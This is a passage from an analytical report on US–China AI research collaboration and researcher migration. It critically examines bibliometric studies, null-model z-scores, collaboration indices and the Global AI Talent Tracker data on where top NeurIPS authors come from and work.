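| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Web of Science, 2025 | Worldwide network of joint AI papers | Peak in 2017–2021, split from 2022 |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | Merged databases, 2021 | Number of US–China AI papers | 9,660 in 2021, below a 2019 peak |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | Merged databases, 2021 | Number of US–China AI papers | 10,470 in 2021, up 2.1% |
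| ETO | Merged databases, 2021 | Number of US–China AI papers | Up about 3% in 2021 |
| The Strategist | Web of Science, 2024 | Weighted US–China papers in 74 technologies | Peak in 2019 |
| Boothby and Schneider | Scopus, 2022 | Share of Chinese AI papers with any foreign coauthor | 23% in 2015, 16% in 2022 |
| Li and colleagues | 13 top conferences, 2024 | Share of author pairs that cross a border | Peak in 2010–2014 in most branches |

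The earliest peaks in the table are in shares rather than numbers of papers. The most complete count shows the number of joint AI papers still growing in 2021. The main evidence for a real drop in numbers is ASPI's 2019 peak, which covers a much wider set of fields than AI. A peak in joint AI papers after 2021 is quite possible, but the AI Index and ETO figures stop too early to show it.

### China's growth

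The growth of China's own research lowers the share of its papers that are joint. In AI, Hung found that China's share of the world's publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025.

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026) shows the effect across all fields of science. China's publications in Scopus rose from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and those without a foreign coauthor rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. (Wagner describes the overall growth as 54%, but by these counts the total more than doubled.) Internationally coauthored papers therefore rose by about 64%, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of China's publications fell from 23% to 18%.

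The timing also suggests that growth was the main factor in AI. Boothby and Schneider found that the share of Chinese AI papers with a foreign coauthor rose from 7% in 2009 to 23% in 2015 and then declined. The China Initiative began in late 2018 and the pandemic a year later, so neither can have started the decline. The share of American AI papers with a foreign coauthor rose from 24% in 2003 to 39% in 2022.

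Growth may also have made researchers less likely to seek partners abroad. Boothby and Schneider cite earlier work showing that countries tend to collaborate less with other countries in fields where they have enough resources at home. A professor in Hefei who needed a Californian partner's equipment or expertise in 2010 might have found both locally by 2022. If the share of joint papers falls for this reason, ties have really loosened, but not because a government ordered it.

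ASPI's intensity measure reduces the effect of China's growth but doesn't remove it. China's share of the papers in ASPI's data rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, while the yearly total grew fivefold, so China's output grew about 15 times. If American output had stayed the same, the measure's denominator would have grown by the square root of 15, or nearly four times. So if intensity has returned to about its 2005 level, there is roughly four times as much joint work as in 2005, or more if American output also grew.

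According to ASPI, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, and slightly more than a quarter did in 2024. China's domestic growth can't explain this drop, because the ratio excludes papers written entirely within China. The share fell because Chinese researchers were working relatively more with other countries. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th in 2005 to eighth in 2024 among China's partner countries by intensity of collaboration. ASPI attributes the shift both to security concerns in the West and to deliberate Chinese outreach to other countries.

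The United States can decline in this way and still rank first. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises Hook's analysis, which found that China was the strongest collaborator in AI for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

### The pandemic and politics

The pandemic disrupted the travel and conferences through which many collaborations begin. In the 2023 AI Index, the number of AI conference papers worldwide fell 20% from 2019 to 2021. The 2022 edition, which showed the spurious fall in US–China papers, also showed slight declines in joint papers between most other pairs of countries, including the United States and Canada. Missing records probably caused some of those declines too, but they are still a reason to doubt explanations that involve only the United States and China.

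A pandemic effect should fade, however, and ASPI found no recovery in joint US–China research across its critical technologies, even though travel had resumed by 2024. The pandemic also can't easily explain why joint US–China papers in all fields fell in 2021 while international papers in general rose, unless China's longer border closure accounts for the difference.

Political pressure would fit both facts. The Strategist points out that the downturn coincided with the China Initiative and concludes that Western research-security policies are having an effect. The timing is weak evidence, though. Many papers published in 2020 came from projects that started before the China Initiative, so a decline that began right after 2019 is early for a policy effect.

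Wagner looks for signs of political pressure by comparing fields. If American security policy drove Chinese researchers and their foreign partners apart, the sensitive fields should show the biggest losses. Instead, after 2018, China's international share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, materials science, physics and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other fields with little military use. Wagner concludes that governments made collaboration harder everywhere, and that scientists gave up the ties they valued least and kept the most valuable ones.

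This result has two problems as a measure of US–China ties. Wagner's share covers coauthors from any foreign country, so a Wuhan laboratory that replaced a partner in Michigan with one in Manchester would not change the share, and ASPI's figures suggest that such replacements were common. Percentage points can also mislead, because a field in which half of all papers are international can fall much further than one in which a fifth are. Wagner acknowledges that the data can't be used to attribute any change to a particular policy and don't include partnerships that fear prevented from forming.

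Politics might also change how researchers describe their work. Wagner compared the wording of about 9,000 computer-science papers from Chinese institutions, before and after 2018, with a worldwide sample. "Malware" became 83% less frequent in the Chinese papers and 11% less frequent worldwide, while "cryptography" fell by 63% in the Chinese papers and 6% worldwide. Wagner reads this as scientists avoiding words that attract suspicion. But "drone" rose by 629% in the Chinese papers, more than four times the worldwide rise, which is hard to explain if authors were trying to avoid attention. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers, while "face recognition" declined by about a third in both groups. In a sample this small, the frequency of some rare terms will change a lot by chance. The comparison also covers all papers from Chinese institutions, and most of these papers have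 no foreign coauthor whose position the authors might want to protect.

China's growth explains much of the falling share, and probably all of the early decline. Politics is the most plausible explanation for the rest, but national totals can't distinguish its effect from that of China's outreach to new partners. Studies of the China Initiative can better isolate the effect of politics because they compare affected scientists with unaffected ones.

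### Migration between the two countries

Many of the people who write joint papers have worked in both countries. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) traced them using about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 in Microsoft Academic Graph. They identified 362,929 AI scientists, defined as people with at least three papers, most of them about AI. China had 105,103 of them and the United States 94,363.

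The researchers inferred moves from changes of affiliation and left out anyone with posts in both countries at the same time, to avoid counting visiting titles as moves. They also left out people who moved before publishing anything, such as Chinese students who had no papers when they came to the United States for a doctorate.

China was the largest source of AI scientists moving to the United States, and the United States was the largest source of those moving to China. A program that guesses ancestry from names classified 98.8% of those moving to the United States and 96.0% of those moving to China as Asian or Pacific Islander, a category much broader than Chinese. The scientists who moved to China were on average more experienced, more productive and more cited than those who moved to the United States. However, the 100 leading institutions hired 37% of those arriving in the United States,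 compared with 20% of those arriving in China.

Scientists who moved between the two countries kept ties to the country they had left. AlShebli and colleagues compared them with scientists in their new country who had not moved but had similar career lengths, output and citations. Among scientists in China, those who had come from the United States wrote 54% of their later papers with US-based coauthors, against 2.8% for the others. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China wrote 42% of their later papers with China-based coauthors, against 1.5% for the others. Over ten years, the share of papers with such coauthors fell from 57% to about 36% for those who had moved to China and rose from 45% to 51% for those who had moved to the United States.

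Errors in telling authors apart could exaggerate these gaps, because a record that merges different people looks like one prolific person who moved and kept coauthors in both places. The rule against simultaneous posts probably removed many such cases. The remaining errors are unlikely to explain a 20- to 30-fold gap, but they could explain part of the movers' higher productivity.

### Whether collaboration makes the papers better

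AlShebli and colleagues also asked whether joint papers have more impact, measured by citations in the first two years. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and called it joint if at least one coauthor worked in the other country. They compared each joint paper with papers led from the same country that had no coauthor in the other, matched by year, team size and the last author's institution. For example, they would compare a five-author paper led from Tsinghua University in 2018 that had a coauthor in the United States with five-author Tsinghua papers from 2018 that did not.

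Chinese-led papers with American coauthors received more citations than those without throughout the two decades. American-led papers with Chinese coauthors had no citation advantage in the first decade, but had a clear one in the last five years of the data. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of seven other branches of computer science. It also remained when the researchers counted five years of citations and when they used a broader definition of AI.

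The evidence for science as a whole is mixed. AlShebli and colleagues cite a study of six broad fields that found domestic collaborations had more impact than international ones for both the United States and China. Wagner found the opposite for China, whose international papers received 72–86% more citations than the world average for their field and year between 2018 and 2022. China's purely domestic papers were 15% below average in 2018 and reached the average only around 2024.

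Joint papers may get more citations because collaboration improves the work, or because stronger scientists are more likely to have partners abroad. The migration results make the second explanation plausible. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China were more productive and more cited than their colleagues, and nearly 20 times as likely to write papers with Americans. Strong scientists are therefore overrepresented on joint papers led from China. Matching by institution doesn't remove this difference, because an institution such as Tsinghua has both strong and weak research groups.

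To deal with this, AlShebli and colleagues compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the joint papers still did better, especially in recent years. The ability of the last author, who heads the laboratory, can't explain that gap, but the other authors differ. A professor may bring a foreign partner into the most promising project, or the best student in the group may be the one with contacts abroad. Either would produce the same result even if collaboration itself had no benefit.

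Joint papers may also have more readers. If a Chinese coauthor presents the work in Shanghai and Beijing, Chinese researchers will hear of it and cite it. AlShebli and colleagues tested for the effect of home-country citations by excluding American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led ones. Their test still counts the citations most likely to come through the foreign partner, such as Chinese citations to an American-led paper with a Chinese coauthor. Excluding citations from both countries would be a better test.

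The researchers' check on conference acceptances avoids this problem, because reviewers decide before anyone cites the paper. Joint papers appeared in five top AI conferences at a higher rate than other papers, and those conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. But the researchers did not match these papers by team size or institution, so the higher rate could be due to stronger research groups.

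Chinese coauthors added nothing to American-led papers when Chinese AI research was weaker and a good deal once it was stronger, as one would expect if the partner's skill matters. But the benefit may come from working with good scientists rather than from collaboration between these two countries in particular. American-led papers also did better with British, Canadian and Australian partners, though the gain was largest with Chinese ones. Chinese-led papers gained less from American partners than from Indian, South Korean, Australian, British or Canadian ones.

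AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States might therefore lose more than China if joint work stopped. That conclusion depends on whether the advantage is a real effect of collaboration and on which partners each side would find instead. It also rests on data that end in 2021, before much of the field turned to large language models. A stronger test would use partnerships that ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, as some may have because of the American investigations that began in 2018.

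## Joint work compared with what chance would produce

The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) lists 13,631 AI papers from 2003 to 2022 with authors in both China and the United States, more than for any other pair of countries. Each of the ten most prolific pairs includes at least one of the two countries. The highest-ranked pair with neither is the United Kingdom and Germany, with 2,166 papers. Ranking pairs by their number of joint papers mostly shows which countries publish a lot.

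Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, use France to illustrate the problem. In 2021 France shared 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these made up about 5% of Italy's joint work with other countries and almost 15% of Tunisia's.

Percentages are biased towards countries that do a lot of joint work. France does, so it will make up a large part of any small country's total even if nobody there prefers French colleagues. To judge whether 15% is high, an analyst needs to know how many papers Tunisia and France would share if researchers chose foreign partners without regard to country. A null model estimates this number by randomising the data so that only chance and country size determine the ties.

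### Randomising the network

Gallo and colleagues collected 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, along with 1,239,696 other papers that cite them. They left out papers whose authors they could not place in a country. For each year, they built a network of countries in which the weight of each link is the number of joint papers between the two countries. A paper with authors in three countries adds one to each of three links, as NCSES's *Technical Appendix* explains for a similar network. They also built a second set of networks showing how often papers from one country cite papers from another.

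The next step is to estimate what each year's network would look like if countries had no favourite partners. The model preserves, on average, the number of countries each country works with and its volume, meaning the total weight of its links. Many sets of probabilities would do this, so the researchers chose the one with the maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching both figures. Any other choice would add an assumption about who works with whom.

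Under this model, the probability that two countries share exactly w papers in a year (for w of 1 or more) is

P(w) = p × (1 − r) × r^(w − 1)

Here p is the probability that the pair shares any papers, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the two countries' volumes. If the pair shares papers, the average number is 1/(1 − r) and the standard deviation is √r/(1 − r). With r = 0.99, for example, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5. For two countries with large volumes, the standard deviation of the random numbers is therefore about as large as their average.

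Gallo and colleagues drew 500 random networks for each year and calculated a z-score for every pair:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose two countries shared 60 papers, and in five random networks they shared 10, 40, 70, 130 and 250. The random networks average 100 with a standard deviation of about 85, so z = (60 − 100)/85 = −0.47. Ten years later the two countries share 150 papers, but both now write many more papers with other countries too, and the random networks average 300 with a standard deviation of 255, so z = −0.59. The number of joint papers has more than doubled, but the tie is weaker compared with chance.

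### More joint papers, further below expectation

Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China have shared more AI papers and citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, and that both numbers kept growing. But the numbers expected by chance, estimated from random networks, were higher and grew faster, and the z-scores for both papers and citations gradually fell from 2000 to 2021.

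Because the standard deviation is about as large as the expected number of joint papers, the z-score for a large pair of countries is close to observed/expected − 1. Even with no joint papers, it would be only about −1. The US–China tie therefore can't reach the usual threshold for an abnormally weak tie, a z-score below −2. The finding is better read as a fall in the ratio of observed to expected papers.

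Unlike China's international share, this ratio doesn't fall when domestic output grows, because the collaboration network excludes papers written entirely within China. A falling z-score broadly means that the two countries' collaboration with the rest of the world grew faster than their collaboration with each other.

Gallo and colleagues also treat Hong Kong as separate from China. A paper by laboratories in Shenzhen and Hong Kong therefore counts as international work for China, which raises the number of papers China would be expected to share with the United States by chance. Grouping Hong Kong with the mainland would probably narrow the gap between expected and actual joint papers somewhat.

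The researchers call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. By that standard, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or countries that have old connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had about the same number of international collaborations, so the difference comes from how they spread those collaborations across countries.

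A z-score of 2 requires about three times as many joint papers as chance would produce. A small country that relies heavily on one large partner can reach that level, but two large countries seldom do. Both totals therefore consist largely of smaller countries, and they measure each pole's reach better than the strength of its main partnerships.

### Size or rivalry

Gallo and colleagues found that the countries with the most AI papers, not only the United States and China, were mostly diverging from one another by this measure. The same was true of the largest producers inside the European Union, even though France and Germany have no rivalry like that between the United States and China, and common programmes fund cross-border research. The United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and France all have significant ties with less productive neighbours, but not with each other.

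Size can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose six countries each have 10 ties to the others. In a random network, each pair would be expected to share 2. If two of the countries expand to 30 ties each while the other four stay at 10, the expected number between the two large countries rises from 2 to more than 15, because the small ones don't have enough ties to absorb the rest. Actual joint work between the two would have to grow about eightfold to match that number, although each country's total has only tripled.

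China lagged well behind the United States in international AI papers in the 1990s and had roughly caught up by the end of the data. Few scientists choose colleagues in proportion to each country's research output, so as China grew, joint papers were likely to fall further below the number expected by chance, whatever the two governments did.

This explanation can still hold even though the United Kingdom and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, moved closer to the United States. The null model keeps each country's total volume fixed, so if American researchers share fewer papers with China than expected, they must share more than expected with other countries taken together. As the gap between the United States and China widened, some countries were therefore bound to move towards the United States and others towards China. The model does not determine which countries moved in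 which direction, and language and alliances could well matter.

A better test would treat the European Union as one country. If its ties with the United States also fell increasingly below the level in the random networks, size could explain most of the US–China result.

Distance also affects collaboration, but the null model leaves it out. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications in all fields from 3,794 cities. They found that distance held back international collaboration more in 2022 than in 2000, with the average coefficient rising from 0.37 to 0.48. Countries on opposite sides of the Pacific would therefore have drifted apart to some extent even if their governments had been friendly.

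Wu and colleagues then estimated how much two countries favour each other after accounting for distance and each city's general tendency to collaborate. The preference between the United States and China was close to zero throughout and declined further after 2015. On this evidence, distance may explain much of the shortfall, but something else has weakened the tie since then.

The timing also fits poorly with recent politics as the explanation. The z-scores were already falling in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative began in late 2018. The data on joint papers end in 2021, so the programme could have affected at most three years of them, and the pandemic disrupted two of those.

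### Countries linked to both poles

Gallo and colleagues also studied how other countries moved in relation to the United States and China. They plotted each pair's z-scores for papers and citations from 2000 to 2021, smoothed the paths and grouped those with similar shapes. Both scores rose in one group, which they call convergence, and fell in another, which they call divergence. In the remaining two groups, mainly the citation score changed.

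Among the 30 most productive countries, the United Kingdom and Germany converged with the United States and diverged from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel converged with both, and the researchers think these countries could keep ideas flowing between the United States and China.

These labels describe the direction of change in a tie, not its strength. India's relationship with the United States weakened sharply, but the two countries still collaborate significantly. The researchers also rescaled every path to the same range before grouping them, so a group can contain both small and large shifts.

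To check the results, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other null models. One corrects a weakness of the maximum-entropy model, which matches each country's volume only on average. In any single random network, a country may have far more or fewer ties than it really had, which widens the spread of the results and makes the z-scores smaller. The researchers used a regression to remove the part of each link explained by this variation in a country's total ties. After this correction, the divergence between the United States and China was stronger.

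The other check shuffles the real network. A program picks two links, say between countries A and B and between C and D, and swaps the partners, so that A now works with D and C with B. Each country keeps its real volume of joint work. The researchers generated 1,000 shuffled networks for each year. The United States and China diverged in this check too, but the bridges disappeared.

| Country | Maximum entropy | Corrected for variance | Shuffled links |
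|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | United States | United States | United States |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | China | China | China |
| France, Netherlands, Israel | Both | Both | Only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Both | Both | Neither |
| Australia | China | Both | Neither |
| Spain | China | China | Neither |

The table shows which pole each country converged with. Under the shuffling method, no country converged with both. Gallo and colleagues say the two checks confirm their findings, which is fair for the gap between the United States and China but not for the bridges. The two methods that found bridges are also versions of the same model, so their agreement adds little support.

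There is good reason to trust the shuffling less, because it may hardly move the heaviest links, and the US–China link is the heaviest of all. To avoid a bias, the program accepts a swap with a probability of one divided by the product of the two links' weights. For two links of 1,000 papers each, it accepts about one attempt in a million. Incomplete shuffling would leave the random networks too similar to the real one, which would hide some of the gap but couldn't create one. It could, however, distort the results for third countries.

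*Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners* (2026) supports part of the bridge finding for Europe. It measures how intensely countries collaborate relative to their size. For the 14 western members of the EU, intensity with China rose from 0.09 in 2000 to 0.28 in 2024, when intensity with the United States was 0.50. The estimates for China are rough, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

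Raw counts give a different ranking in computing. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) finds that in recent years the same 14 countries wrote more two-country computer science papers with China than with the United States. The two results cover different fields, but China's much larger publication output could by itself explain the difference.

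### Simpler measures for all of science

Several simpler measures also adjust for size, and they give conflicting answers about the United States and China.

| Measure | Field and period | Benchmark for joint papers | Result for the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score (Gallo and colleagues) | AI, 2000–2021 | Random networks | Below expectation, gap widening |
| Preference (Wu and colleagues) | All fields, 2000–2022 | Distance and cities' tendency to collaborate | Near zero, falling since 2015 |
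| Collaboration index (NCSES) | All fields, 2003 and 2022 | Partner's share of international papers | Up from 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Affinity (Okamura) | 15 fields including AI, to 2021 | All papers from either country | Up for two decades, down in most fields from about 2019 |

The collaboration index in NCSES's *Publications Output* divides China's share of international papers with an American author by its share of all international papers worldwide. In 2022 both shares were about 24%, giving an index of 1.00. NCSES interprets this to mean that the two countries worked together in proportion to their overall rates of international collaboration. By this measure China was a closer partner of the United States than Britain (0.84) or Germany (0.87), but less close than Canada (1.32).

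An index of 1.00 does not correspond to chance. Suppose four countries with no preference among partners produce six international papers, one for each possible pair. Each country appears on three of the six papers and shares one of its three with any given partner, so every index is (1/3)/(3/6) = 0.67. If they instead produce four papers, each with a different set of three countries, every index is (2/3)/(3/4) = 0.89. The index is higher only because each paper has more countries on it.

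Papers of this kind have become more common, according to Clarivate, and the American index rose for 12 of the 15 partners that NCSES lists. Some of China's rise from 0.84 to 1.00 is therefore probably an artefact. Comparing only 2003 with 2022 also hides a recent reversal. The share of American international papers with a Chinese coauthor rose from 7% in 2004 to 26% in 2020, then fell to 24% in 2022.

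Small countries get the most extreme values. In the National Science Board's figures for AI, the index is 30.42 for Slovakia with Czechia and 15.79 for Serbia with Hungary. The United States can't have values that high with any partner in the all-fields data. It was on 32% of all international papers in 2022, so even a country whose only partner was the United States would have an index of about 3.1.

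Okamura's affinity measure, joint papers as a share of all papers from either country, does not adjust for how many joint papers chance would produce. Suppose the United States publishes 100 papers, China publishes 20 and they share 2, giving an affinity of 2/118, or 1.7%. China then grows to 100 papers, and one Chinese paper in ten still has an American coauthor. Affinity triples to 10/190, or 5.3%, although Chinese researchers are no more likely than before to work with Americans. This effect probably accounts for part of the long rise that Okamura found. Okamura compares the rise with US–Japan affinity, which stayed flat for a decade, but Japan's output did not grow as China's did.

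Okamura and Gallo et al. both used OpenAlex and covered AI over much the same years, so their opposite results for the period before 2019 come mainly from their choice of measure. American and Chinese researchers wrote a growing share of their papers together, but their joint work also fell behind what chance would produce between two research systems of that size.

The fall in affinity after 2019 is harder to explain by size. Kitajima and Okamura calculated one minus affinity, which they call collaboration distance, between the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan. The distance between the United States and China shrank fastest in the early 2010s, perhaps partly because of the Chinese papers missing from OpenAlex, and began to widen in 2019 in the natural sciences. No other pair showed the same reversal. China's growth should have lowered its affinity with Japan even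 more than with the United States, because Chinese papers make up most of the China–Japan total. The pandemic should have affected the other pairs too. Kitajima and Okamura conclude that geopolitics was involved, and their comparison is better evidence for a political break around 2019 than the long decline in the z-scores.

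## Where top AI researchers come from and where they work

Researchers' careers can tie the two countries together even without joint papers. The main source on AI researchers' careers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo started in 2020. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's centre for China, published a third edition in September 2026.

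### How the tracker works

MacroPolo sampled researchers who had papers accepted at a single year's NeurIPS conference and recorded each person's country of first degree, place of graduate study and current employer. It treated the country of the first degree as the person's origin and counted graduate students as working where they study. Because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, MacroPolo calls these researchers roughly the top 20% in AI. The label is imprecise because an acceptance rate describes papers, and many good researchers never submit to NeurIPS.

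The method grew out of a smaller study, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which covered the 2018 conference. It identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and researched a random sample of 69. Of those born in China, 59% worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. With so few people, the margin of error on the 59% is about 12 percentage points either way. The study also looked at all 113 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, a much more selective group. Ten were born in China, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one.

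MacroPolo's study assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, so it counted Microsoft Research Asia as American. This rule matters for later comparisons.

### The 2019 and 2022 editions

The first full edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that American institutions employed nearly 60% of them and Chinese institutions about 11%. But China was the largest source of researchers, with 29% of the sample compared with 20% for the United States. Of those with a first degree from China, 56% were in the United States and 34% in China. Of those who had also finished graduate school in the United States, 88% had stayed there to work.

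MacroPolo used the data to estimate how much the United States depended on researchers of Chinese origin. If all of them had to leave and returned to China, American institutions would lose 29% of their top-tier researchers, China's number would more than double, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. This is an extreme case, because some would move to Canada or Europe instead, and American employers would replace some of those who left. It still gives a rough upper limit on the immediate damage, which counts of joint papers cannot provide.

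The share of authors with a Chinese first degree had risen to 47% by the 2022 conference, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). About 18% had an American first degree, according to a New York Times report quoted by OODA Loop, a technology news site. The United States was still the most common place to work. Researchers of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of top-tier staff at American institutions, up from 58% three years earlier.

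Researchers worldwide were moving abroad less. In 2022, 42% worked outside the country where they earned their first degree, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Almost all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. American visa rules aimed at Chinese students can't explain the change in India, so the pandemic and the growth of AI jobs outside the United States probably kept some Chinese researchers at home too.

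### The 2025 edition

The Carnegie Endowment covered 10,280 (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026) of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, or 40%, compared with a much smaller random sample in 2022. The larger sample was practical because the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own details. AI coding tools processed the histories and people checked the results (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026).

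| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| US origin | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Researchers of Chinese origin who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

China overtook the United States as a workplace for these authors between 2022 and 2025. More of the authors had started out in China, and a larger share of those who started there stayed. These two changes contributed about equally. With retention still at 57%, the first change would have raised China's share of the workforce by about 6 points. Higher retention alone would have raised it by 5 to 6 points. Together they raised it by about 13 points.

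China still attracts very few top AI researchers from elsewhere. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 57% of the sample, and 69% of them work in China, which is about 39% of the whole sample. Everyone working in China makes up 41%, so about 97% of the top researchers working there also took their first degree there. Over the past two years, China has tried to recruit more foreign researchers by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's retention rate of 69% remains below that of South Korea (77%) and the United States (89%), though it has passed Europe's (60%).

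### Whom the United States lost

The American share of top researchers fell from 59% to 34%, but the tracker's figures suggest that this was mostly for reasons other than Chinese researchers leaving or no longer coming. Carnegie found that the share of Chinese graduates among researchers working in the United States rose by 4 percentage points after 2022. KrASIA gives the 2022 share as 38%, so it should now be about 42%. These shares make it possible to split the American workforce by origin and express each part as a share of all the authors sampled.

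| Researchers at US institutions, by origin | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 12% |
| China | 16% | 14% |
| Other countries | 25% | 8% |
| Total | 59% | 34% |

Researchers from third countries account for about two-thirds of the fall, and those from China for less than 2 percentage points of it. These figures are shares of a conference that quadrupled in size, so the number of researchers in each group may not have fallen. At least at this conference, American AI research depends more on people trained in China than it did in 2019, even though a smaller proportion of Chinese graduates now go to the United States.

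Carnegie also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. About 34% of the 10,280 researchers, or 3,500, worked in the United States, and about 13%, or 1,340, had taken their first degree there. The difference is close to the reported gain, and the same subtraction for China gives nearly the reported loss. The net figures therefore reflect moves over whole careers, not just those made in 2025. Someone who left Shanghai for graduate school in 1998 counts towards China's loss as much as someone who left in 2024, so the balance could stay negative for years after more researchers had begun returning than leaving.

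### Thirty to one

Carnegie found 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every researcher of American origin working in China, down from 46 in 2022.

The ratio is based on very few researchers of American origin working in China. If 42% of the researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, the 2025 sample has nearly 1,500 of them, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies only about 50 people who went the other way. The 2022 number must have been smaller. If that sample was about the size of the 2019 one, it was only two or three, and one more would have lowered the ratio by ten or more. The fall from 46 to 30 may be real, but there is too little data to establish it.

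Many of those 50 may not be Americans either. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* found that 11% of AI-related bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 went to non-US citizens. If the same proportion holds for the roughly 1,340 researchers of American origin, about 150 of them were foreign students. Chinese students who went home after college would be far more likely than Americans to end up in Beijing, and a third of those 150 would account for all 50.

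The same report shows why trackers infer nationality from the first degree instead of the doctorate. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates in the United States in 2022, so a tracker that relied on the doctorate would count as American most of the foreign researchers it is meant to identify.

### Two sets of shares for 2022

Carnegie publications give different figures for where top researchers worked in 2022. The third edition gives 46% for the United States and 27% for China (46.4% and 27.1% in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*). The Carnegie commentary *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 42% and 28% for the same conference.

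The headquarters rule could explain this. The 2020 edition used headquarters for some of its figures and researchers' physical location for others. Counting by headquarters adds Microsoft's staff in Beijing and Google's in London and Zurich to the American total, but removes only those working in China from the Chinese total. A difference of 4 points for the United States and 1 point for China fits this pattern well, with the other 3 points coming from American laboratories in third countries. This is an inference, and a recalculation of the 2022 sample could produce a similar gap.

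Whether researchers are counted by headquarters or by location has little effect on the main result. The United States led by 19 or 14 points in 2022, depending on the rule, and by 2025 China led by 6 or 7. But if the 46% American share for 2022 counts by headquarters and the 34% share for 2025 counts by location, the change of rule accounts for up to 4 points of the American fall.

### The 100 researchers who were already there

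The tracker samples different people at each conference, so it can't show whether individuals moved. The sample for its 2020 edition, which Sheehan had worked on, included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they worked. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

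If the 100 are a fair sample of all the Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who worked at American institutions in 2019, the stay rate for that larger group is probably between 79% and 92%. This is a 95% interval, the range of true rates for which a result of 87 would not be surprising. By the same calculation, between about 6% and 17% went to China. Even at the low end, about four in five stayed through six years that included the China Initiative, a pandemic and repeated proposals to restrict Chinese students. The sample's 87% rate is also close to the historical rate of about 90% that Sheehan and Zhuang cite for Chinese researchers who came for doctorates.

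The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in classifying people who work for multinationals. If Sheehan and Zhuang kept to the headquarters rule, they would have counted someone who moved from Google in California to Microsoft in Beijing as having stayed. The result also doesn't cover people who arrived after 2019, who may be less settled.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models some American start-ups now build on. A stay rate gives every researcher equal weight, so it does not show that at least one of the ten changed the competition between the two countries.

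### Why most stayed but fewer came

A tracker shows the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China doubling, from 34% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. This is compatible with the 87% stay rate because returning scientists can't have caused most of the rise. To reach 69% by returns alone, more than half of the Chinese-origin researchers in the United States would have had to go back, and the follow-up found that one in ten did.

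New researchers can explain why the share of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from 34% in 2019 to 69% six years later. Of every 100 Chinese-origin authors at the 2019 conference, 56 were in the United States, 34 in China and 10 elsewhere. At the rates that Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 49 would still be in the United States six years later and 40 would be in China. The conference quadrupled over those years, so if the number of Chinese-origin authors grew at the same pace, there would be 300 new ones. For 69% of all 400 to work in China, about 236 of the newcomers, or 79%, would have to be there.

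The same example shows why the American position can look both strong and weak. About a quarter of Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States in 2025, or 100 of the 400 in the example. The number working there has grown from 56 to 100, but their share has fallen from 56% to 25%.

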